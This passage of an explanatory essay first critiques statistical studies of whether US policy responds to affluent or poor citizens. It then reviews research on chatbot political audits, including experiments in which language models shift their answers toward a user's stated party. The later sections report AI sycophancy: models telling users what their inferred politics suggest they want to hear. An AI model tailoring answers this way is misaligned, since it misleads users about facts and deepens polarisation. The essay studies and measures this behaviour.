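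A correlation of 0.94 means that the groups' support rises and falls together closely from policy to policy, which makes the slopes hard to separate. It does not mean that the groups agree 94 percent of the time, which is how the podcast Strength In Numbers describes it in a summary of Enns's article. If support among the affluent were exactly 30 points higher than everyone else's on every policy, the correlation would be 1.

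Before they corrected for measurement error, Gilens and Page obtained estimates that were precise but, in their view, implausible. The coefficient for average citizens was −0.93, with a standard error of 0.24, as if the government did the opposite of what they wanted. For the affluent it was 1.66, more than a one-for-one response. Gilens and Page attributed both results to errors that the two preference measures share. If the wording of a question raises support among both the affluent and average citizens, their recorded preferences will look more similar than their real ones.

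To estimate this shared error, Gilens found 161 sets of questions that pollsters had asked in different versions within the same year. Without shared error, support among affluent respondents on one version should be as closely related to support among median-income respondents on another version as on the same version. The relationship was weaker across versions, and Gilens attributed the difference to error. He subtracted this error, which made up 17 percent of the covariance between the two groups' support. If the variances are unchanged, this lowers the correlation from 0.94 to about 0.78, and the standard errors grow by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.9.

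The results therefore depend heavily on the correction, which Enns argues is too large. One pair of questions asked about federal laws against privacy violations. In one version the laws would make violations a criminal offence, and in the other they could put companies out of business. Support for the harsher version was 13 to 16 points lower in all three income groups. That gap probably reflects a real difference in what people wanted, but Gilens's method counts it as error. Chance differences between survey samples and real changes of opinion between surveys would also inflate his estimate of the error.

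Enns then tried 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the median had a positive and statistically significant slope. In more than half, the result was either that or another of the negative slopes that Gilens considers implausible. Changing the kind of correction altered the results even more:

| Correction to Gilens and Page's model | Median | Affluent | Interest groups |
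|---|---|---|---|
| For shared error, as they did it | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| For random error only | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| For both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 0.45 |

These corrections deal with different kinds of error, so their results needn't agree. Still, the correction in the middle row reverses the famous result using Gilens's own estimates of his measures' reliability. The coefficient for interest groups hardly changes, because their positions are only weakly correlated with anyone else's preferences.

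### What selecting on gaps does to the slopes

Gilens's other strategy, keeping only the policies with a preference gap, seems to avoid these problems and lowers the correlation between the preferences of the poor and the affluent from 0.84 to 0.60. Enns's main objection is that it introduces *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern holds within each part of the data but disappears or reverses in the combined data.

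Four invented policies are enough to produce it. Group A stands for the affluent and group B for the poor.

| Policy | A's support | B's support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 |

Group A supports policies 1 and 2 more than group B does. Between policies 1 and 2, support rises by 20 points in both groups and the chance of adoption rises by 0.10. Group B supports policies 3 and 4 more than group A does, and the same increases occur between those two policies. Within each pair, A and B therefore have the same slope.

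In the pooled data, however, a line through all four policies rises by 0.15 for every 20 points of A's support and falls by 0.05 for every 20 points of B's. An analyst who looked only at these slopes would conclude that the government follows A's preferences and goes slightly against B's.

This happens because policies 1 and 2 are more likely to be adopted to begin with. Group A supports both more than B does, so they lie towards the upper end of A's range of support and the lower end of B's. Their higher chance of adoption therefore tilts A's line up and B's line down.

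Including only policies with large gaps between the groups' support makes this separation worse. If affluent support exceeds poor support by more than 10 points, it must be above 10 percent, and if it falls short by more than 10 points, it must be below 90 percent. The excluded policies, on which the groups nearly agreed, would have filled in the overlap. In Gilens's data, the affluent were also the more supportive group on more of the policies, and those policies passed more often.

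Enns tested in three ways whether this could account for Gilens's results. He first simulated 1,000 datasets with the same averages and correlations as Gilens's, in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence but policies that the affluent preferred had a higher baseline chance of being adopted. Gilens's method gave median slopes of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data. The method can therefore show almost no influence for the poor even when they have as much as the affluent.

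He then returned to the real policies and discarded some so that, at each level of a group's support, the affluent were keener than the poor on half of the remaining policies and the poor were keener on the other half. The slope for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.44, and the slope for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Finally, he kept all 723 policies and added a variable equal to 1 if the affluent were keener and 0 otherwise, which allows the two kinds of policy to have different baselines. The slopes became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

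The evidence for people at the median income is weaker. Their slope rises from −0.01 to 0.66 with the matched policies, but there are only 166 of these. With the added variable, the slope is 0.25, which could be due to chance.

Other studies that selected on preference gaps had reached odder conclusions. Kopkin and Roberts (2023) found essentially no responsiveness to women, and Mathisen (2024) found that policy moved against women's preferences, even though women are more than half the population and vote more than men do. When Enns allowed for different baselines, the slope for women became positive and significant in both datasets, and the slope for Democrats went from close to zero to positive.

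Some researchers use the gap as a variable in the regression instead of selecting on it, but this doesn't help either. If the equation is

adoption = *a* + *b* × (affluent support − poor support) + error

then the slope for the affluent is *b* and the slope for the poor is −*b*, whatever the data look like. The equation assumes the very inequality that the researcher wants to test. In simulations with equal influence, Enns found a significant coefficient 31 percent of the time.

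Bartels, in the 2023 chapter that distinguished congruence from influence, recommended including the middle group's support alongside the gap. This removes the forced symmetry but is equivalent to the original regression. In Gilens's data, the coefficients are 2.401 on the median's support and 5.166 on the gap between the affluent and the median. Because the gap is the affluent's support minus the median's, the median's own slope is 2.401 − 5.166 = −2.765, the same as in a regression on the two groups' support. Gilens considers negative slopes like this one implausible.

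### Several explanations for the same numbers

Enns shows that Gilens's method can find inequality where there is none. It doesn't follow that there is none. In the example, a single equation without any difference in baselines reproduces all four chances exactly:

adoption = 0.10 + 0.0075*A* − 0.0025*B*

Here *A* and *B* are each group's support in percentage points. For policy 1, the equation gives 0.10 + 0.375 − 0.075 = 0.40. If this equation is right, the pooled slopes are correct and the government favours group A. But other equations fit equally well if the baseline can differ between policies that A prefers and policies that B prefers.

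| Explanation | Slope for A | Slope for B | Baseline when A is keener | Baseline when B is keener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal influence, one baseline | 0.0075 | −0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal influence | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Only A has influence | 0.005 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Only B has influence | 0 | 0.005 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Every row gives 0.40, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. (The negative baseline in the last row is an extrapolation to zero support, far from any of the four policies.) The two slopes add up to 0.005 in every row. The data determine only this sum, not how it divides between A and B, because A's support and B's support rise together within each pair.

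Comparing policies with preference gaps of different sizes might help distinguish unequal influence from a difference in baselines, but adding more policies of the same kind wouldn't. If influence is unequal, a 40-point gap should affect adoption twice as much as a 20-point gap, whereas a difference in baselines has the same effect in both cases. But this would be hard to estimate well when real preferences are as closely correlated as those in Gilens's data.

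The argument is then about what the baseline difference means. In the example, A's support is 50 percent on both policies 1 and 4, and B's is 40 points higher on policy 4, yet policy 4 is less likely to pass. It's hard to believe that politicians turn against a proposal because the poor like it. The political scientist Robert Erikson suggested in 2015 that policies popular with the poor face a harder political environment, with opposition from interest groups, the very rich or the politicians themselves. On this view, the environment is a confounder, and part of the apparent responsiveness to the affluent is spurious.

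But the affluent may also exert some of their influence through the environment. If their donations helped make Congress hostile to what the poor want, they are partly responsible for the higher baseline, and Enns's added variable removes that influence from their slope. Controlling for the developer removed the public's indirect influence in the media example for the same reason. Enns's variable is especially suspect because he computes it from the two groups' preferences rather than measuring an outside factor independently.

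In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the political conclusions change much if policies are still more likely to pass when the affluent prefer them. Enns replied that a higher baseline isn't responsiveness and may not be an advantage at all. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, by $700 million. The proposal belongs to the group that passes more often because the affluent supported it more than the poor did. But 83 percent of the affluent did not support it, so a better chance of passing would hardly have served them.

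Enns is right that this is a strange advantage, and that a politician is unlikely to know or care which of two groups dislikes a cut slightly less. The example is less telling when the affluent want a policy. They supported a line-item veto and spending budget surpluses on Medicare equally, at 84 percent each. The poor supported the veto less than the affluent did and the Medicare spending more, and the model gives the veto the better chance. Gelman's earlier work on voting in rich and poor states suggests another possibility. It found that the positions of upper-income voters differed more between Republican and Democratic states than those of lower-income voters did, so upper-income positions would better predict what politicians do even if the politicians weren't responding to them.

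### No evidence of inequality is not evidence of equality

After Enns corrected for the paradox, the slopes for the poor and the affluent looked much the same. He warns against reading this as equal responsiveness. To show why, he simulated three worlds that differed in who had influence and applied the matching method to each.

| Who influences policy in the simulation | Estimated slope for the poor | Estimated slope for the affluent |
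|---|---|---|
| Both, equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The method gives nearly the same answer every time. Even among policies with a gap of more than 10 points, the two groups' preferences correlate at about 0.6, so when only one group influences policy, the other appears to influence it too. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds to particular income groups. The same goes for men and women, and for supporters of different parties.

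Selecting on gaps can miss influence that a group has, while the corrected method can show influence that a group lacks. Using both doesn't help, because a researcher would need to know which conditions produced the data to know which result to believe.

### The public as a whole

Enns couldn't separate the income groups, so he put the public as a whole into the equation alongside the interest groups. With every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups was within the margin of error. When he allowed for random measurement error, the public's coefficient was nearly twice that of business. He concluded that public opinion and interest groups both matter.

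The comparison with interest groups is statistically sound because their positions are nearly uncorrelated with public opinion. The claim that policy responds to *the public* has weaker support. The public's preferences have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the affluent, so a government that listened only to the affluent would produce much the same coefficient. By Enns's own argument, the result can't show that anyone below the 90th percentile has influence. It is evidence against the idea that business groups alone determine policy, unless some other factor moves both opinion and policy.

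Influence may also run from policymakers to the public. Bartels, replying to Gilens in Boston Review, points out that Gilens counted the Iraq War as responsive to the public, although the Bush administration had campaigned hard to win public support for it. Recording opinion before the decision wouldn't settle which way the influence ran, because the persuasion can come earlier still, as it did with the company that advertised its chattier assistant in advance.

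Bartels also doubts that yes-or-no coding can capture what people wanted. Most Americans with an opinion on the 2001 tax cuts favoured them, which makes the cuts look responsive, but surveys suggest that most would have preferred smaller cuts, spread more widely. In a 2002 survey, 40 percent said they hadn't thought about the matter, so they may have had no preference for policy to respond to.

### Earlier critics and Gilens's replies

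Some objections predate Enns's article. Bartels had found that United States senators responded unequally to rich and poor constituents, which seemed to support Gilens. Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson repeated that analysis in 2011 with two much larger datasets and did not find the inequality. They also asked why politicians would ignore a majority that could vote them out. Ignoring it would be safe only if the majority didn't notice or didn't care enough to act.

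In 2015, Enns offered another answer, which he called *coincidental representation*. He argued that policy usually matches what middle-income voters want, so they don't rebel, even if it matches only because the affluent want the same. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that policy and middle-class preferences don't coincide often enough to keep those voters satisfied. He noted that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured become law.

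In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns answered that this figure came from only 5.1 percent of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes would have differed between 1981 and 2004. That is a small number, but a minor rule change counts as much in it as a trillion-dollar tax cut. Both sides also measured congruence, so neither side's figures show how much influence the middle has.

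In 2015 Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the 2014 study's test greatly underestimates the influence of people at the median income. Gilens disputed the simulations the following year in an article subtitled "The devil's in the detail".

In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien examined only policies on which majorities of middle-income and affluent people disagreed. Gilens's evidence of inequality should have been strongest there, but it disappeared. Strength In Numbers describes their result as close to a coin flip between the two groups. The groups could win equally often because they have equal influence or because the government ignores both.

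Neither Gilens nor Page appears to have published a reply to Enns's 2026 article, though Enns thanks Gilens for his comments on it. The political theorist Terry Bouricius posted a response beneath the article that applies to both sides. He writes that nearly all members of Congress are in the top 10 percent of incomes and naturally share the preferences of their economic class. They could enact what affluent people want by following their own preferences, without responding to anyone. The association between policy and affluent opinion would then be spurious. Data on public support and adopted policies could not reveal this without data on legislators' own preferences, which Gilens's equations leave out.

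Enns recommends other kinds of evidence. Researchers can survey groups whose preferences differ more from everyone else's, such as small business owners or the very rich, or link campaign donations to what legislators do. They can also run experiments. In an audit study, for example, they send officials requests that differ only in a detail about the sender, such as a name that suggests a particular race. Because they assign that detail at random, it isn't systematically related to anything else that might affect the reply, and they don't need cases where two groups disagree.

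## How much do outputs change with the user who is asking?

An audit study of officials needs many officials, because someone who received the same letter under two names would notice. A language model has no record of an earlier request unless the developer supplies one, so a researcher can ask one model the same question as a Democrat and again as a Republican, and compare the answers. In most research on chatbots' political opinions, researchers instead ask each question without saying who is asking, then look for the group of people whose survey answers are most similar to the chatbot's.

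### What an opinion audit measures

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the pattern for these *opinion audits*. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since replaced, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

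Survey answers usually have an order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that says "not at all". The researchers therefore used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With *W* for this distance and *N* for the number of possible answers,

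alignment = average over questions of [1 − *W*/(*N* − 1)]

The largest possible distance is *N* − 1 steps, so alignment runs from 0 to 1. The following example uses an invented question with four answers.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Alignment with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model that always says "a fair amount" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |
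| Model that picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |

For the model that always says "a fair amount", 40 percent of the public are one step away on one side, 20 percent are one step away on the other, and 10 percent are two steps away. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the alignment is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. The model that picks at random scores higher, although nobody's opinion affects its answers.

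Something like this may have happened in the real data. Ada, an early OpenAI model trained only on internet text, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal. A later model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, scored between 0.66 and 0.72. It tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. It was also closer to liberals (0.72) than to the very conservative (0.66).

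Alignment measures congruence, so a score of 0.72 with liberals doesn't show that liberals influenced the model. Santurkar and colleagues write that models reflect the opinions of the people involved in designing them, but the distances they measure can't test that causal claim.

Later audits used other questionnaires and mostly reached the same result. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found most of them left of centre. Many people took such findings as evidence that developers had built their own politics into their products. That conclusion assumes that a model has one political position and would show it to any user.

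Santurkar and colleagues had already found that a model's answers became modestly more like a group's when they told it that it belonged to that group or instructed it to pretend that it did. But a model that answers as a Democrat on request is following an instruction, and this result doesn't show whether it would also change its answers for a user who is a Democrat.

### The same questions from different askers

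*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what it infers the user believes or wants to hear. Some definitions include a value judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes models that "excessively" agree with users or flatter them. Without the judgement, sycophancy is a form of responsiveness to users that an experiment can measure.

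For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) ran such an experiment in April 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-R1. All five developers have since released newer models.

The study began with a conventional audit in which six models each answered 1,643 questions with no information about the asker. All six leaned left. The researchers then chose 587 questions, including the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, and asked them under six conditions. One condition repeated the plain question, and the others put a sentence before it, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

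For each of the 500 Pew questions, the researchers calculated whether the model's answer was closer to the Democrats' survey answers or the Republicans'.

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the answer is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |
| No information | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of "no information" |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |

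The ranges cover the six models, all of which went from mostly agreeing with Democrats to mostly agreeing with Republicans when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, five of the six crossed from the left half of the scale to the right. GPT-4o moved the same way but stayed on the left.

The researcher's sentence in the table is a control for the effect of having any introduction at all. It changed the models' replies little and in no consistent direction. Introductions from researchers at a progressive and a conservative think tank had the same kinds of effect as the explicit party labels, but weaker. Chance variation in the replies is too small to matter here. When the main conditions were repeated three more times, the typical variation between runs was about a fifth of the shift for the conservative asker.

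The researchers chose which user identity to state, as in an audit study of officials, so the stated identity caused the change in outputs. Groups' preferences were too correlated in Gilens's data to show which group had influence, but that correlation is not a problem here.

Choosing the questions with the largest partisan gaps is also less harmful here than it was for Gilens, because each question is compared with itself, but it does make the average effect larger. On the 30 most partisan questions, the conservative introduction moved the answers away from Democrats by 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over all 500 questions was about 0.15, and it would presumably be smaller still on questions where the parties hardly differ.

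### Does the left lean come from guessing who the auditor is?

Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the models' left lean under the plain question is itself partly sycophancy. In their account, a model infers from a bare survey question that an academic is asking, and gives the left-leaning answers it predicts academics want.

Researchers asked the models what answer "the person asking this question wants to hear", using the 30 most partisan questions. With no information about the asker, the models named the answer Democrats favour 75 percent of the time and the one Republicans favour 11 percent of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87 percent of the time for a progressive asker and 19 percent for a conservative one. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94 percent of replies. Most replies cited the multiple-choice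 format as the clue.

These results fit the argument, but they also fit a rival explanation, in which a model has a left lean of its own, whatever its origin, and also adapts to users who reveal their politics. Such a model might treat the Democratic answer as correct and therefore report it as the answer a researcher wants to hear. The probe can't rule this out, especially since the models gave both the expected answer and their own in the same reply. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves caution that a model's account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer.

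Two of their smaller tests support the rival explanation. In one, they asked the models to place the default asker on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. If the models took the asker for a moderate, it's hard to see why pleasing that person would require such left-leaning answers.

The researchers also introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree who had received a survey in the post. If the lean were mainly an accommodation to academics, it should shrink noticeably for the retiree. The answers moved away from Democrats by 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 reacted more strongly than the others, by 0.14 for the ordinary American and 0.11 for the retiree, so accommodation to academics may explain the lean better in some models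 than in others. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that a model might still expect a retiree to want left-leaning answers, and that no introduction is certain to be neutral. They don't claim that the lean would disappear with a neutral introduction.

### Why the conservative cue has more effect

The researchers also found that, by their main measure, the conservative introduction moved the answers 8.0 times as far as the progressive one. They infer from this that the plain question already implies a progressive asker, so stating it adds little.

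However, if 74 percent of the answers are already closer to Democrats, a leftward shift can add at most 26 points, while a rightward shift can subtract up to 74. The size of the asymmetry therefore depends heavily on the scale. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the rightward shift is 45 points (from 73.5 to 28.5 percent) and the leftward shift is 15.5 points (from 73.5 to 89 percent), a ratio of about three to one. In log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent, the ratio is about two to one.

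The distance measure also makes leftward shifts hard to see. The researchers counted a leftward shift as a fall in the distance to Democrats, and a model that already gives the typical Democrat's answer can't get closer. Suppose half the Democrats choose answer 1 on a four-point question, the other half choose answer 2, and all the Republicans choose answer 4. A model that moves from 2 to 1 has moved left. Its distance to Republicans grows from two steps to three, but its distance to Democrats stays at half a step, so the measure records no leftward shift.

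With four runs of each question instead of one, the average leftward shift by this measure fell from 0.010 to 0.000. The "eight times" ratio is unreliable because its denominator is so close to zero. The finding that the conservative introduction has the larger effect is fairly secure, since it holds for all six models.

The asymmetry also adds little information beyond the default answers themselves. Those answers lie about three quarters of the way from the conservative asker's answers to the progressive asker's, so the shift from the default is larger for the conservative asker. This is true whether the default reflects a guess about the auditor or a lean in the model itself.

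Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models that leaned furthest left by default shifted furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They conclude that the correlation is a sign of accommodation, because a model with real political commitments ought to resist more.

But the shift is the difference between the default answers and the answers to the conservative, so the default enters both sides of the correlation. Let *B* be how far left a model is by default and *C* how far left it is for the conservative asker. The shift is *B* − *C*. If *B* and *C* are unrelated and have the same variance *v*, then the covariance of *B* with *B* − *C* is *v*, the variance of *B* − *C* is 2*v*, and

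correlation = *v* / √(*v* × 2*v*) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

A correlation of about 0.7 can appear even when a model's default lean is unrelated to how it treats conservatives. The same arithmetic gives −0.71 for the leftward shift, compared with the −0.79 the researchers found. With only six models, the usual 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.98. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that limited room at the ends of the scale would also predict both correlations.

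The experiment shows that the models don't express one fixed position to every user. It doesn't establish how much of the lean in an ordinary audit is sycophancy, but the results for the retiree and the ordinary American suggest that little of it is for most of these models.

### Other models and other countries

The nearest thing to a replication is a Brazilian study, *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026). It tested 21 models on 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics and collected 47,376 responses. The prompts described the user as left-wing, described the user as right-wing, or gave no description. Because each left-wing statement had a right-wing counterpart, a model that tends to agree with everything would score zero. The Political Compass Test is not balanced in this way. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, it has 36 right-wing statements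 and 20 left-wing ones, so a respondent who tends to agree will score further to the right.

All 21 models moved towards the user's stated side, and most crossed from left to right for the right-wing user. The size of the shift varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B moved least, and Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano moved most, but model size explained almost none of the variation. Answers about the economy and public security changed a lot, while those about corruption and democratic institutions changed less.

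Most of the models shifted further for the right-wing user than for the left-wing user, as in the American study. Grok 4.1, one of the exceptions, was the only model that started on the right, and it shifted further for the left-wing user. This fits the explanation that models shift less toward the side they start on because they have less room to move that way. Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to explain, because it started on the left and still shifted further left than right.

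In the American study, the same Gemini model had moved much further right, so the asymmetry seems to depend on the questions as well as the model. Soares and colleagues suspect it comes from their own statements, because a right-wing statement may be worded more strongly than its left-wing counterpart, so endorsing it would take a bigger change of position.

Older work supports this. In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues gave chatbots biographies of German voters and politicians and found sycophantic replies. The effect was stronger for supporters of some parties, such as the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, than for others. There is now good evidence from three countries that users' stated politics change a chatbot's answers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Törnberg and Schimmel's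 experiment on the models that replaced theirs, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

### Written answers, and answers that change by themselves

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, studied short written answers, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use than multiple-choice answers. They wrote 573 questions about the election and put each in 22 versions, some of which added a sentence such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They sent the resulting 12,606 prompts to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024, and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

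To compare so many texts, the researchers used a small language model that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then computed the *cosine distance* between two lists **u** and **v**:

distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Here **u** · **v** is found by multiplying the numbers in the same position in each list and adding the results, and ‖**u**‖ is the length of **u** drawn as an arrow. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

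All the models gave different answers to users with different identities, with an average distance of around 0.08 between answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed the most and GPT-4's usually changed the least, while GPT-4o's changed mainly with the user's political affiliation. When a self-described Democrat asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the health care debate, the answer opened with the Democrats' aim of wider and more affordable access. The answer to a Republican opened with the Republican priorities of less government involvement and lower costs. The two answers shared much of their content but differed in order and emphasis.

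The distance measures how much an answer changed, but not in which direction. An answer to a Democrat could move towards what Democrats want, move away from it, or change only in wording, and all three could score 0.08. These figures are therefore evidence that the models are sensitive to who is asking. Showing that they are *responsive* would require a directional measure, such as the closeness to each party's survey answers used in the later study.

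Some of the distance may be unrelated to the user. Answers to factual questions, such as the date of the election, also varied a little with the asker's identity, so Cen and colleagues treat that variation as a baseline. Answers to identical prompts also changed from day to day, even though the researchers had turned off random word selection and most of the models had no internet access.

Other changes were abrupt and lasting. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name. On 3 September several Claude and GPT models changed at the same time, and nobody outside the companies knows why. The new answers usually differed only slightly. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to apologise before declining to predict the vote.

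A researcher who asked as a Democrat in August and as a Republican in October could easily mistake the effect of a model update for a response to the user. The researcher needs to ask both versions of the question on the same day, preferably several times. The way answers are collected can also distort the results. To save money, the researchers in this study cut off every answer after about 100 words, and a mid-October jump in the results for the online version of GPT-4o seems to have come from an increase in unfinished answers.

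It is also hard to tell from changes over time what the models were responding to. After Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models more often named her as the most "charismatic" or "compassionate" candidate and Donald Trump as the most "competent". Cen and colleagues don't treat these shifts as an effect of the nomination, because too much else happened in the same weeks.

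### An identity is a poor substitute for a preference

These experiments all varied who the user was, but influence, as defined at the start, concerns what the user wants, and a user's identity doesn't always show this. A conservative Republican who asks for a model's view may want to hear that view, or may be checking what the other side thinks. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes research he did with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, in which Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. If that holds generally, a model that shifts right for a Republican is following a stereotype rather than giving the answer most Republicans would choose.

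The wording is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could mean "answer as a conservative would", in which case a model that changes its answer is just following instructions. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of their result.

A better test would vary identity and preference separately on the same question. One user could say "I'm a Republican and I'd like to see stricter gun laws", and another "I'm a Republican and I'd like to see looser ones". If the answers differed, the system would be responding to the preference. If they changed only when "Republican" became "Democrat", it would be responding only to the party label.

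Hall and Sho Miyazaki came closer to this in Japan, where they gave models voter profiles that included policy positions and asked which party each voter should support. Stanford's institute for international studies, FSI, reports that five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning positions. The researchers attribute this to which websites the models can access. As Hall explains in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, many news organisations block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while some campaign websites do not. The advice depended on the voters' positions, but the available websites helped determine which party the models recommended for a given set of positions.

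Outside experiments, users usually reveal their politics gradually rather than in a single sentence, and a product with memory can accumulate the clues. According to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), the context of long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints. An experiment that describes the user in a one-line introduction could understate or exaggerate this effect.

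### Telling pleasing from informing

An AI system may give users different answers for reasons other than flattery. A good teacher also says different things to different pupils, because they start with different mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, Zanoni Dias, one of the Brazilian researchers, told La Banca (2026) that pleasing the user is difficult to distinguish from giving a correct answer.

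*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI adviser that knows more than the user about some fact. The adviser aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well off, and the second aim gives it a reason to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

The method depends on separating the user's *prior belief*, which is what they think is true before they ask, from their *preference*, which here is what they would like to be true. A party label combines the two. An adviser who only wants to inform needs to know the belief to correct it, but doesn't need to know the preference. If the advice changes with the preference while the belief stays the same, the adviser is trying to please.

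A simplified example, which is not the paper's own model, shows how the numbers could work. Suppose the question is how far a new policy would reduce poverty, on a scale from 0 to 10. The user always ends up halfway between their prior belief and the advice. The adviser aims for a final belief that is 80 percent the truth and 20 percent what the user would like. To move someone to a given point when they only go halfway, the advice has to be twice that point minus the prior belief:

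advice = 2 × (0.8 × truth + 0.2 × preference) − belief

= 1.6 × truth + 0.4 × preference − 1 × belief

If the truth is 4, and the user believes 6 but would like it to be 8, the advice is 6.4 + 3.2 − 6 = 3.6. The user ends up believing 4.8, which is 0.8 above the truth. Advisers with other aims would have different coefficients.

| What the adviser aims for | Effect of the preference | Effect of the belief | Effect of the truth |
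|---|---|---|---|
| Only to inform | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 80% to inform, 20% to please | 0.4 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Only to please | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A researcher can write any preference and any belief into a prompt, but can't change how much the policy really reduces poverty. The effect of the truth can still be calculated in this example, because the effects in each row add up to 1. (If the truth, the preference and the belief were all one point higher, the advice would be one point higher too.) If the measured effects of the preference and the belief are 0.4 and −1, the effect of the truth is 1 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.6. Egorov and Sonin show that in their model, too, varying stated preferences and prior beliefs independently reveals how much the advice responds to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts.

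Varying a user's preference and belief together, as a party label does, would be misleading. In the middle row, a user whose preference and belief are both one point higher gets advice that is 0.6 points lower (0.4 − 1 = −0.6). The adviser would seem to resist its users, although its advice partly caters to them.

The method assumes that the adviser behaves roughly as the model describes, and a chatbot may not. It also needs a question with a true answer. Many items in political audits, such as whether the death penalty should be an option, have no agreed answer, so responsiveness to facts is undefined for them.

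In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who understand the adviser's motives can discount the predictable tilt. They still learn less than they would from a purely accurate adviser, because the advice depends less on the truth (in the example, the effect of the truth on the advice drops from 2 to 1.6). Users who underestimate the motive mistake the tilt for information, so their politics distort their beliefs about facts. The damage is greatest when what people want to be true differs from what they already believe.

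Experimental evidence suggests that the informative part can outweigh the flattering part. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) let people consult an AI system before making choices. The system's sycophancy was typical of leading models, which they found were not becoming more sycophantic over time. On average, the advice drew people's choices closer together, even though sycophancy should push people further in the direction they already lean. The effect was smaller when the researchers made the system more sycophantic. Only 6 of 249 experts predicted both that a sycophantic AI would bring choices together and that sycophancy itself would push them apart.

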